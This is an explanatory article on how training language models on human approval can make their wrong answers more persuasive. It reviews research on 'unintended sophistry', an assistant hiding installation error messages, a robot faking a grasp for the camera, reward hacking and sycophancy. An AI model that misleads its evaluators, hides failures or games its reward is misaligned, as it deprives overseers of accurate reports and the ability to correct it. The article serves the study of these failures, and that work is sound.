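# How training on human approval can make a language model's wrong answers more convincing

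## How models are trained on human approval, and how approval differs from correctness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward derived from human judgements. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, few people could define a helpful answer, but they can usually say which of two answers is more helpful. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Developers still use it, alongside newer techniques, to turn a raw language model into something a person can talk to.

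The reward in this procedure records what people think of an answer. If they can check the answer completely, that is nearly the same as recording whether it is right. Often they cannot, because the answer depends on a long document that they have three minutes to skim, or on a program too tangled to follow. Training may then favour convincing answers over correct ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training and reported that it does. Evaluators approved more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF, while the model hardly improved at the tasks. The meaning of this result depends on how the model was trained and what the experimenters counted.

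### The steps of RLHF

A language model is first pretrained to predict text, using a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. This teaches it to continue whatever passage it receives, but not yet to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has been trained further, gives the name and Bush's dates in office, then stops.

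The recipe that later accounts treat as standard comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate examples of good answers written by contractors. About 40 contractors worked on the project, and the training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts.

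Next, instead of writing answers, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which the researchers considered quite high for such a complex task. Still, in more than a quarter of comparisons, the result depended on which contractor was judging.

From these comparisons the researchers fitted a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Nobody specifies what the number for a given answer should be. The fitting adjusts the scores until the gaps between them predict the contractors' choices, by the rule

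P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had earlier used the same rule to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, and they compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a gap in points gives the chance that one player beats the other.

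The last step is reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, meaning a rule that produces outputs with certain probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts with no human labels in this step, and the reward model, trained on people's earlier judgments, scored the answers in place of human raters.

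Optimization against an imperfect score can go too far, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Leaving aside an extra term that preserves skill on ordinary text, the training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

for a prompt x and an answer y. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the supervised fine-tuned model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times likelier than it was at the start costs 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and hence the usual name, KL penalty. It depends on the probabilities alone. A given shift costs the same whether it makes the answers truer or merely more persuasive.

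Developers today usually repeat these steps. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating their preference data and reward models. The preference labels can come from language models as well as people, according to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on reward signals from a variety of sources. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that comes with tests, developers can reward correct answers directly. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert counts it among the main areas of innovation in the field. Developers still use human judgement for the many tasks that a program can't check.

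### Correctness, human approval and training reward

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that talk of "better" models easily runs together.

An output is correct if it meets a reference standard. In the study's reading task, the standard is the answer that several readers agreed on when they had no time limit. In its programming task, a program is correct if it passes every test that comes with the problem. Developers would like to train on correctness, but for most tasks, establishing it takes experts, often several, with ample time, which is too expensive for large-scale training.

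Developers ask individual people, who usually work under time pressure, to check a model's outputs. Human approval means that such a person judges an output correct after checking it. Developers use approval as a substitute for correctness because it is affordable, but it is subject to the evaluators' weaknesses. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which evaluators missed subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

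Even approval takes too long to collect at every step of training. Christiano and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. One of their simulated robots learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. Training therefore relies on an automatic score that stands in for approval, called the training reward. This is usually the output of a reward model, though it can come from a simpler automatic test. The training reward inherits the evaluators' weaknesses and adds errors of its own. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time.

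Collecting new human judgements during training can correct a learned reward that has drifted away from what people approve of. If the policy has found answers that score well but read badly, people will mark them down when they see them, and Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. New judgements help much less when approval itself differs from correctness, because new evaluators with the same skill and the same few minutes tend to miss what the earlier ones missed. The original method does allow for human error when fitting the reward, but it assumes a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which accounts for slips and not for a mistake that most people make in the same direction.

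The way developers collect preferences also slightly weakens the link between approval and correctness. A comparison records which answer is better, but as Lambert notes, all the answers may be wrong. The instructions given to labelers also affect this link. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and asked their labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

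In an early example from robotics, human approval differed from correctness. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the public announcement of work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was trained to grasp objects and judged by evaluators watching video. The policy learned to place the manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators rewarded this because it looked like a real grasp from that angle. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. This narrowed the verification gap, the difference between what the evaluators could establish and what was true.

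*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions the simulated robot hand and constructs a similar example with a software assistant. An assistant that fails to install a program can redirect the error messages so that the user never sees them. A user who takes the absence of errors as a good sign will prefer this to a failure with visible errors, so training on that preference rewards hiding the messages.

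### Measuring evaluators' mistakes

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong. Evaluators approve 35 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so the approval rate is 55%. They made 35 mistakes by approving 20 wrong answers and rejecting 15 right ones, so the evaluation error rate is 35%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they approved, which is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

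Approval can rise after training for good or bad reasons. Three invented continuations of the example show how to use the other measures to tell them apart.

| | Right answers (approved) | Wrong answers (approved) | Approval rate | Evaluation error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 (35) | 50 (20) | 55% | 35% | 40% |
| The model is right more often | 70 (49) | 30 (12) | 61% | 33% | 40% |
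| Wrong answers convince more people | 50 (35) | 50 (30) | 65% | 45% | 60% |
| All answers convince more people | 50 (45) | 50 (30) | 75% | 35% | 60% |

Someone who looked only at the approval rate would choose the model in the bottom row, even though it is right no more often than it was before training. The evaluation error rate stays the same because evaluators accept ten more wrong answers but reject ten fewer right ones. Only the false positive rate shows that evaluators are accepting more wrong answers.

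Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were that an output was correct, in steps of 25 percentage points, and counted anything above 50% as approval, so "unsure" did not count as approval. They computed the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, if the model stopped making obvious mistakes, the hard-to-spot ones would remain and the rate would rise, even if no single answer had become more persuasive.

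The paper's formulas for the evaluation error rate and the false positive rate use the symbol for the training reward where the one for the evaluators' verdict belongs. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the definitions in words refer to human evaluation.

### Unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues use the term "unintended sophistry", or "U-Sophistry", for a model becoming better at misleading evaluators when its developers did not intend this. The definition does not require the model to have an aim of its own, or any internal record that its answer is false. Wen and colleagues look for U-Sophistry in the measures just defined, expecting approval to rise out of proportion to correctness and both the evaluation error rate and the false positive rate to increase. They contrast it with intended sophistry, which researchers cause deliberately by prompting a model to deceive, fine-tuning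 it on bad behaviour or building a reward with known flaws. Such experiments can show what a misleading model looks like, but not whether ordinary training produces one.

Unintended sophistry is related to three better-known faults but distinct from them. Hallucination is making up information, which Ouyang and colleagues measured on tasks where the answer should draw only on a given text. A model can hallucinate without fooling anyone, and it can also mislead by quoting real passages selectively. Sycophancy is fitting answers to what a user believes or wants to hear. OpenAI said, for example, that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and validated their doubts. Unintended sophistry, by contrast, can work on an evaluator who has no stake in the answer. Reward hacking is raising the training reward without doing better at the intended task, and it is often easy to see. Wen and colleagues'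 examples include a boat in a video game that went in circles hitting the same target, and summaries that scored well on an automatic measure but were barely readable.

Unintended sophistry is reward hacking that also misleads the people who evaluate the model after training. Wen and colleagues consider it more harmful than obvious reward hacking, because people can reject an output they recognize as bad. They also consider it harder for training to produce. The model learns only from the training reward, not from the evaluators' judgments, so sophistry arises only if behavior that raises the reward also misleads the evaluators.

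## Why rewarding approval can make wrong answers more convincing

An ordinary training reward can produce sophistry, without anyone wanting it, if four things are true:

1. Evaluators approve some wrong answers because of features they can see, such as a confident tone or a quotation from the source.
2. The training reward rises with the same features.
3. The policy can produce those features more easily than it can produce correct answers.
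4. Whatever raises the reward also persuades people.

The core of this explanation is a hypothesis from Wen and colleagues. If rhetoric sways people, a reward model fitted to people's judgements may have the same weakness, and a policy that raises its reward through rhetoric will then mislead people too. They state the hypothesis cautiously, and each of the four claims faces a serious objection.

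### The premises and the objections to them

An evaluator who cannot fully check an answer will judge it partly by how it looks. This is often sensible, because people who know a subject usually explain it more clearly and quote better evidence than people who don't. An evaluator with only three minutes may do well to trust a well-argued answer. But this habit stops working when training directly rewards how an answer looks. The model can then add quotations to its wrong answers, and evaluators who trust quotations will make mistakes they would not have made before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The law applies here only if the evaluators' mistakes follow a pattern, because the model cannot learn to exploit random mistakes, such as those made out of tiredness.

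A reward model learns to predict evaluators' choices, even when most evaluators prefer a wrong answer. Pooling many people's judgements removes errors that differ from person to person. If one evaluator is biased towards long answers and another towards short ones, a model fitted to both will favour neither. When most people share a bias, however, more comparisons only make the estimate of that bias more precise. A reward model may even exaggerate the bias, because a feature such as length is easier to detect than a flaw in an argument. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and reports that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Wen and colleagues also mention an earlier case in which researchers trained a policy against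 a reward model fitted to upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The policy wrote longer answers of lower quality.

A model can learn to look right sooner than it learns to be right. A confident tone suits almost any question, so the model can learn it once and use it everywhere. It has to work out correct answers question by question, and a reward for past answers may do little to supply knowledge or skill that it lacks. This reasoning applies to questions near or beyond the limit of the model's ability. When the model can already answer a question, the correct answer comes easily and also earns approval, so training will favour it.

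The weakest step in this argument is probably the one from raising the reward to convincing people, because many ways of raising the reward would fool nobody. But some of the reward model's weaknesses come from people, and a trick that exploits one of those will work on people too. Developers also read samples of what their models write. They will notice gibberish, fix the reward and train again, but they are much less likely to do this for an error that has convinced them.

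### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these effects combine. In the objective that Ouyang and colleagues used, an answer earns its reward r and costs β times the logarithm of its growth in probability. At the best possible policy, every answer has the same amount left over after this cost. If one answer had more left than another, moving a little probability to it would raise the total. The logarithm of an answer's growth therefore equals r/β minus a constant, which gives

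new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, an answer that leads another by 0.1 in reward grows 2.7 times as much. A lead of 0.4 makes it grow about 55 times as much.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that a fifth of the correct answers and a fifth of the wrong ones are persuasive. Evaluators have some ability to judge the other, plain answers, approving a correct one with probability 0.60 and a wrong one with probability 0.35. They approve a persuasive answer with probability 0.80 if it is correct and 0.75 if it is wrong. Each answer's reward equals its probability of approval.

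| Kind of answer | Share before training | Reward (probability of approval) | exp(reward/0.1) | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 40% | 0.60 | 403 | 24.7% |
| Correct, persuasive | 10% | 0.80 | 2,981 | 45.6% |
| Wrong, plain | 40% | 0.35 | 33 | 2.0% |
| Wrong, persuasive | 10% | 0.75 | 1,808 | 27.7% |

Correctness rises from 50% to about 70% because correct answers earn more approval than wrong ones. But the evaluators become worse at catching errors, and their false positive rate rises from 43% to about 72%. Plain wrong answers, which evaluators usually reject, have almost vanished, and 93% of the remaining wrong answers are persuasive.

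These two changes cancel out, so wrong answers that evaluators approved made up 21.5% of all outputs before training and about 21.5% afterwards. Someone who relied on every approved answer would be better off after training, because the share of those answers that were correct rose from about 60% to just over 70%.

Now suppose that evaluators cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the reward does not depend on correctness either. Every plain answer has a reward of 0.5 and a 0.5 probability of approval. For every persuasive answer, both values are 0.8. Training can then select only for persuasiveness. Persuasive answers grow from 20% to 83% of outputs, while the share of correct answers stays the same.

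| | Correct | Approval rate | False positive rate | Wrong and approved (share of all outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sensitive to truth, before training | 50% | 53.5% | 43% | 21.5% |
| Reward sensitive to truth, after training | 70% | 73% | 72% | 21.5% |
| Reward blind to truth, before training | 50% | 56% | 56% | 28% |
| Reward blind to truth, after training | 50% | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |

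In both cases, training makes wrong answers more convincing, which raises the false positive rate. Whether people are worse off also depends on how correctness changes. Wen and colleagues found that approval rose while correctness barely moved. This resembles the case where the reward is blind to the truth, and critics have argued that a reward in the experiments was nearly blind to it.

Approval rates alone would not show the difference. Suppose the model is trained on the blind reward, but the evaluators from the first case, who have some skill, judge its answers. Approval then rises from 53.5% to about 73%, as it did when the reward followed their judgement, but correctness stays at 50% instead of reaching 70%.

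The difficulty of the question also matters. With the same truth-sensitive reward, but a question that the model answers correctly only 5% of the time, training raises correct answers to 11% of all outputs and wrong answers that evaluators approve from 41% to 64%. The formula multiplies the probabilities of answers that the model already gives, and persuasive features are easier for this model to produce than correct answers. Before training, 19% of its answers were wrong and persuasive, while only 5% were correct.

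Real training differs from this calculation in several ways. Reinforcement learning algorithms only approximate the formula. The example contains only fixed kinds of answer that become more or less common, whereas a real policy can also learn ways of arguing that it almost never used before, or get better at the task itself. The example treats persuasiveness and correctness as unrelated, although a good argument is probably easier to find for a true conclusion. Its evaluators never learn from experience. The reward equals the probability of approval in both cases, so the example assumes that what raises the reward also persuades people.

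### When preference data amplifies a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to find the condition under which training makes a trait more common. The trait they have in mind is agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed, but the first part of their derivation applies to any trait. Let g be 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the others. The change in how often the trait occurs is then

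Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance under the policy before training, and β is the strength of the KL penalty, as above (they use the letter for its inverse). The covariance is positive when answers with the trait have a larger exp(r/β), on average, than answers without it.

When training changes the model only slightly, comparing the average rewards for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user is enough to predict which kind will become more common. Stronger training can reverse that result, because a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh the averages. The size of the change also depends on how evenly the model was split between the two kinds of answer before training. If it almost always corrected the user, there are hardly any agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

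Preference data can make a reward model favour agreement only through mixed pairs, in which evaluators choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward model will favour agreement on average exactly when the mean log-odds that evaluators prefer the agreeing answer, taken over all mixed pairs, is above zero. The proof assumes unlimited data and evaluators whose choices follow the rule that the reward model uses. If the reward model cannot fit the choices exactly, the mean has to exceed a margin that grows with the misfit.

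The reward can favour correction even when a majority of evaluators choose the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose evaluators choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are about 0.4 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth. The strong rejection in the tenth pair pulls the average slightly below zero, so the reward will favour correction.

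The derivation for agreement also applies to persuasiveness, because it doesn't depend on the trait. If the average log-odds favour persuasive answers over plain ones, gentle training against the resulting reward will make persuasive answers more common. Correct answers can be persuasive too, so this is sophistry only if the average log-odds favour persuasive answers among the wrong ones.

The formula weights every answer by exp(r/β), so it still applies when only the wrong answers to a question are kept. If g is the probability that evaluators approve an answer, the false positive rate on that question rises exactly when exp(r/β) and g have a positive covariance among the model's original wrong answers. Researchers can measure this covariance to test whether the wrong answers that earn more reward are also the ones people tend to approve. If the reward equals the probability of approval,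 the covariance is positive unless evaluators find all the wrong answers equally convincing.

Shapira and colleagues measured only agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, either as a suggested answer or as a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

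They then tested whether this tilt predicts behaviour, using best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and only the one with the highest reward is kept. As n grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. Optimization can therefore reduce agreement as well as increase it, and on most prompts the reward favoured correction. These results don't show how often the reward favours more persuasive wrong answers. Measuring that would require people's verdicts on a set of wrong answers and a reward model's scores for the same answers.

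Their proposed remedy is also harder to apply to persuasive answers. When a prompt contains a false belief, they would reduce the reward for answers that agree with it, by just enough to stop agreement from increasing. A similar penalty on persuasive answers would also lower the reward for correct ones, unless evaluators could identify and exempt them, which they cannot do reliably in the situations that matter here.

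### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even evaluators who aren't swayed by rhetoric can approve wrong answers. Lang and colleagues study an evaluator who knows what a good result is and chooses accordingly, but observes only part of what happened.

Their theory starts from the return G, the total true reward of a sequence of events. Different sequences can produce the same observations, so the evaluator sees an apparent return, G_obs, which is the average of G over those sequences, weighted by how likely the evaluator believes each one is. Standard RLHF on this evaluator's comparisons favours policies with a high average G_obs. The researchers call this average J_obs and the average true return J.

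The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. With these quantities, Lang and colleagues define two faults, each relative to some reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs. The policy looks better partly because the evaluator is more mistaken about it.
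- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower, and so is J. The policy gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but does worse in order to provide it.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going through last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

The paper's main result on these faults, Theorem 4.5, compares a truly optimal policy that does not have the highest possible J_obs with a policy that does but is not truly optimal. The policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly optimal one.

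The proof starts with the fact that, for every sequence, overestimation error minus underestimation error equals G_obs − G, so the average difference is J_obs − J. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, which increases this difference. The average overestimation error must therefore rise, or the average underestimation error must fall.

The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the optimum. It also assumes that evaluators choose between sequences by the usual logistic rule, applied to the returns they expect given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues call this assumption about choices optimistic because they expect real people to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem uses the best possible policy as its baseline, whereas experiments like Wen and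 colleagues' compare a model with its own earlier version. A model could therefore improve on its earlier version and still show deceptive inflation in the theorem's sense.

In the researchers' example of the assistant that hides error messages, the assistant first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Success earns 10 more points, and a visible failure subtracts 5. A failure with hidden error messages subtracts 5 + c, where c represents how much the user minds the hiding.

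Suppose the log confirms the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. The user believes with probability q that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise that it never tried. To this user the result looks worth 1 − q(5 + c). A visible failure looks worth 1 − 5 = −4, which is its true value. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it when

1 − q(5 + c) > −4, or equivalently q < 5/(5 + c).

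With c = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so training favors hiding errors unless the user is more than 83% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA means a hidden failure. With c = 20, the threshold drops to 20%. Now let c = 1 and q = 0.5, and give the installation an even chance of success. Trying with honest logs is worth 3.5 points, and the user estimates its value correctly. Trying with errors hidden is worth only 3 points, but the user estimates it at 4.5, so training on this user's comparisons selects it. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. A successful installation always appears in the log, so the user already knows that CUDA is missing when the log doesn't mention it. Checking whether CUDA runs therefore wouldn't help the user tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. When Lang and colleagues ran the procedure in simulation with an artificial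 evaluator, the policy switched from hiding errors to honest logging exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

More suspicion does not solve the problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best course is to stop after the drivers and collect 1 point. A user who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will value stopping at −4.4. Openly attempting the installation is truly worth −2.5, which looks better, so training selects it. In this behavior, called overjustification, the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail because a visible failure proves that it hid nothing.

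Lang and colleagues also tried accounting for the evaluator's beliefs when fitting the reward. This produced the optimal policy in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case where the assistant hides errors to look better. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to suppress errors, so no number of comparisons can show how the user values the two situations. The gap between J_obs and J would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from that. Someone who knows that an assistant hides every failure will not take silence as a good sign. The researchers consider this unrealistic, and training makes it harder because the policy keeps changing while evaluators form their impressions of it.

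A time limit roughly fits this theory, since someone with three minutes for a long passage observes only part of it. A persuasive argument fits less well, because Lang and colleagues leave out cases where an AI system directly influences what people observe, for example by telling them how its own actions turned out. An answer that quotes the few sentences in its favour has a similar influence, since it draws a hurried reader's attention away from the rest of the passage.

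### How the effect depends on the amount of optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of what happens as optimization against a reward model continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against these smaller models.

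The gold reward first rose and later fell as optimization against the smaller models went on. Two formulas fit the curves, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes the initial gain and b how quickly it wears off. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the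 starting policy, but the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Under standard assumptions, the gold reward would not fall if the reward model's score were the gold reward plus independent noise. Choosing high-scoring answers would partly mean choosing answers whose scores the noise had raised, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the score, but it would keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must break those assumptions or that some other mechanism is at work.

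The gold reward stands for human judgement, which can be wrong, so RLHF can begin to damage correctness before the gold reward falls. Past the peak, the policy finds answers that raise the training reward but lower the gold reward. This is ordinary reward hacking, because the training reward no longer tracks human approval. Sophistry arises before the peak, while the training reward and approval rise together. A developer who stops training at the peak therefore avoids the obvious failures but still has a model that gives convincing wrong answers.

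A small amount of optimization may be enough to make wrong answers more convincing. In the worked example with the truth-sensitive reward, the false positive rate rises from 43% to 72% by the time the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reaches about 0.8, roughly the same as best-of-n sampling with n = 5.

A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only feature these methods over-reward.

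Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. If log M is smaller, allowing the policy to move further brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. If K is large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the attainable gain by about 41%.

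That gain is again in gold reward, which stands for approval and not for correctness.

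## The reading-comprehension experiment

An experiment that separates approval from correctness needs real evaluators and questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Each question concerns a long passage, such as a science fiction story or an article about academic publishing. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or somewhat less than 4,000 English words. The evaluators had three minutes, though most people would need about fifteen to read one passage.

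### The task and the two reward models

QuALITY questions have four answer choices. The votes of three to five people, who had no time limit, determined which one is correct. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct choice and the wrong one with the most votes. A random guess is therefore right half the time, but the remaining wrong answer is the one those readers found most tempting.

The model picks one of the two options and writes an argument for it. Correctness depends only on which option it picks, so a right answer with a bad argument still counts as correct.

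The researchers began with Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 531 answers with arguments from an earlier study of debate by Michael and colleagues, and used the result as the baseline for every comparison. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 8,525 questions, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. They did this twice, with a different reward model each time.

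The task-specific reward model was trained on 8,525 human judgements of answers to questions like these. Each answer came with an argument written by a person or by GPT-4. Khan and colleagues had collected the judgements for their research on debate. They told their judges to do their best and set no time limit, so the judges worked under better conditions than the evaluators in the experiment.

The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type their own prompt and choose the better of two models' replies. Visitors made these comparisons independently of the experiment. Developers widely used Chatbot Arena votes to rank and advertise their models. Wen and colleagues point out that the voters are untrained and anonymous and may spend only a minute on a comparison.

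A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), reports that the policy received only truncated passages during training and the reward models received no passage. This affects how to explain the results.

### The human study

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All were native English speakers with experience in reading and question-answering, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each first judged 10 practice arguments. The researchers then dropped those with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. Because this screening removed the most credulous judges before the experiment began, an unfiltered group might have approved more wrong answers.

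Each evaluator saw the question, the two options, the model's answer with its argument, and the passage. They had to decide which option was correct, choose one of the five confidence levels and give a reason. Nobody argued for the other option, so an evaluator who doubted the model's answer had to find the case against it without help, in a passage too long to read in the time allowed.

A correct verdict paid $3 and any other verdict $1.50. Someone with no idea could expect $2.25 from a guess, so "unsure" was a poor choice if it counted as not correct. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage that option. They also warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities. In this task, correct evaluators earned the same however confident they were, so they had no financial reason to distinguish carefully between 75% and 100%.

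The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the starting model or the trained one. The researchers assigned questions at random and never gave anyone the same question twice, because having seen a question before might have helped the person judge the answer.

The study used 250 questions for each comparison. The researchers drew 200 from questions that both models had got right or both had got wrong, balanced between those two groups, and 50 from questions that only one model had got right. They reweighted the verdicts to account for this sampling when they computed correctness, approval and the evaluation error rate.

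The false positive rate covers only the questions that both models got wrong, which should be about 100 per comparison. Each question has two options, so both models picked the same wrong answer. The evaluators therefore judged the same answers before and after training, and only the arguments had changed. Any rise in this rate beyond sampling error and differences between evaluators must come from the arguments.

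### What happened to approval and error

| | Task-specific reward | General reward |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points |
| Correctness | little change | down 1.8 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Under both rewards, people approved more answers even though the model had not improved at the task. Even before training, the model could not work out the correct answer to most questions. ICLR Blogposts reports that its accuracy in the general-reward comparison was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, on questions where guessing gives 50%.

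The false positive rate rose by about 24 points in both comparisons. If each rate is based on about 100 separate verdicts, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. The exact rates are less reliable, since the same starting model had a false positive rate of 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other, presumably because the questions and verdicts differed.

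The error rate rose about twice as much under the task-specific reward as under the general one, even though the false positive rates rose almost equally. A little arithmetic locates the difference. Errors consist of approved wrong answers and unapproved right ones, so per 100 outputs

change in approved wrong answers = (change in approval + change in errors − change in correctness) / 2

change in approved right answers = (change in approval − change in errors + change in correctness) / 2

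For the general reward, the formulas give a rise of 9.3 in approved wrong answers and 0.1 in approved right answers, so practically all the new approval went to wrong answers. For the task-specific reward, if correctness did not change, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 and approved right answers fell by about 5. Evaluators became more willing to accept wrong answers and apparently less willing to accept right ones. Sampling error could account for the fall of 5, but the rise of 11 is harder to explain that way.

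After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators had an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. When half of the answers are right, someone who guesses will misjudge about half of them, however often they approve. The evaluators approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones, whereas before the model's training they had approved right answers about 14 points more often. With 250 verdicts, the standard error of the error rate is at least 3 points, so the evaluators probably did do worse than chance, though perhaps not by much.

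The general reward brought the evaluators to 48.2%, where their verdicts carried almost no information about which answers were right.

Wen and colleagues compared the trained model's arguments with the starting model's, but did not test evaluators who read for three minutes without seeing an argument. It is unclear, then, how much of the evaluators' difficulty came from the short time and how much from the arguments. The starting model's arguments may also have helped or hurt them. For the task-specific reward, the comparison with chance partly fills this gap, because people who skim a passage should do at least as well as guessing unless the tempting wrong option misleads them.

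The evaluators were also more confident in their mistakes after the model was trained, marking more of its wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. Wen and colleagues call the confidence results preliminary, and the pay scheme is another reason for caution. But the scheme was the same for both models, so it cannot by itself explain the increase.

### Other explanations for the rise

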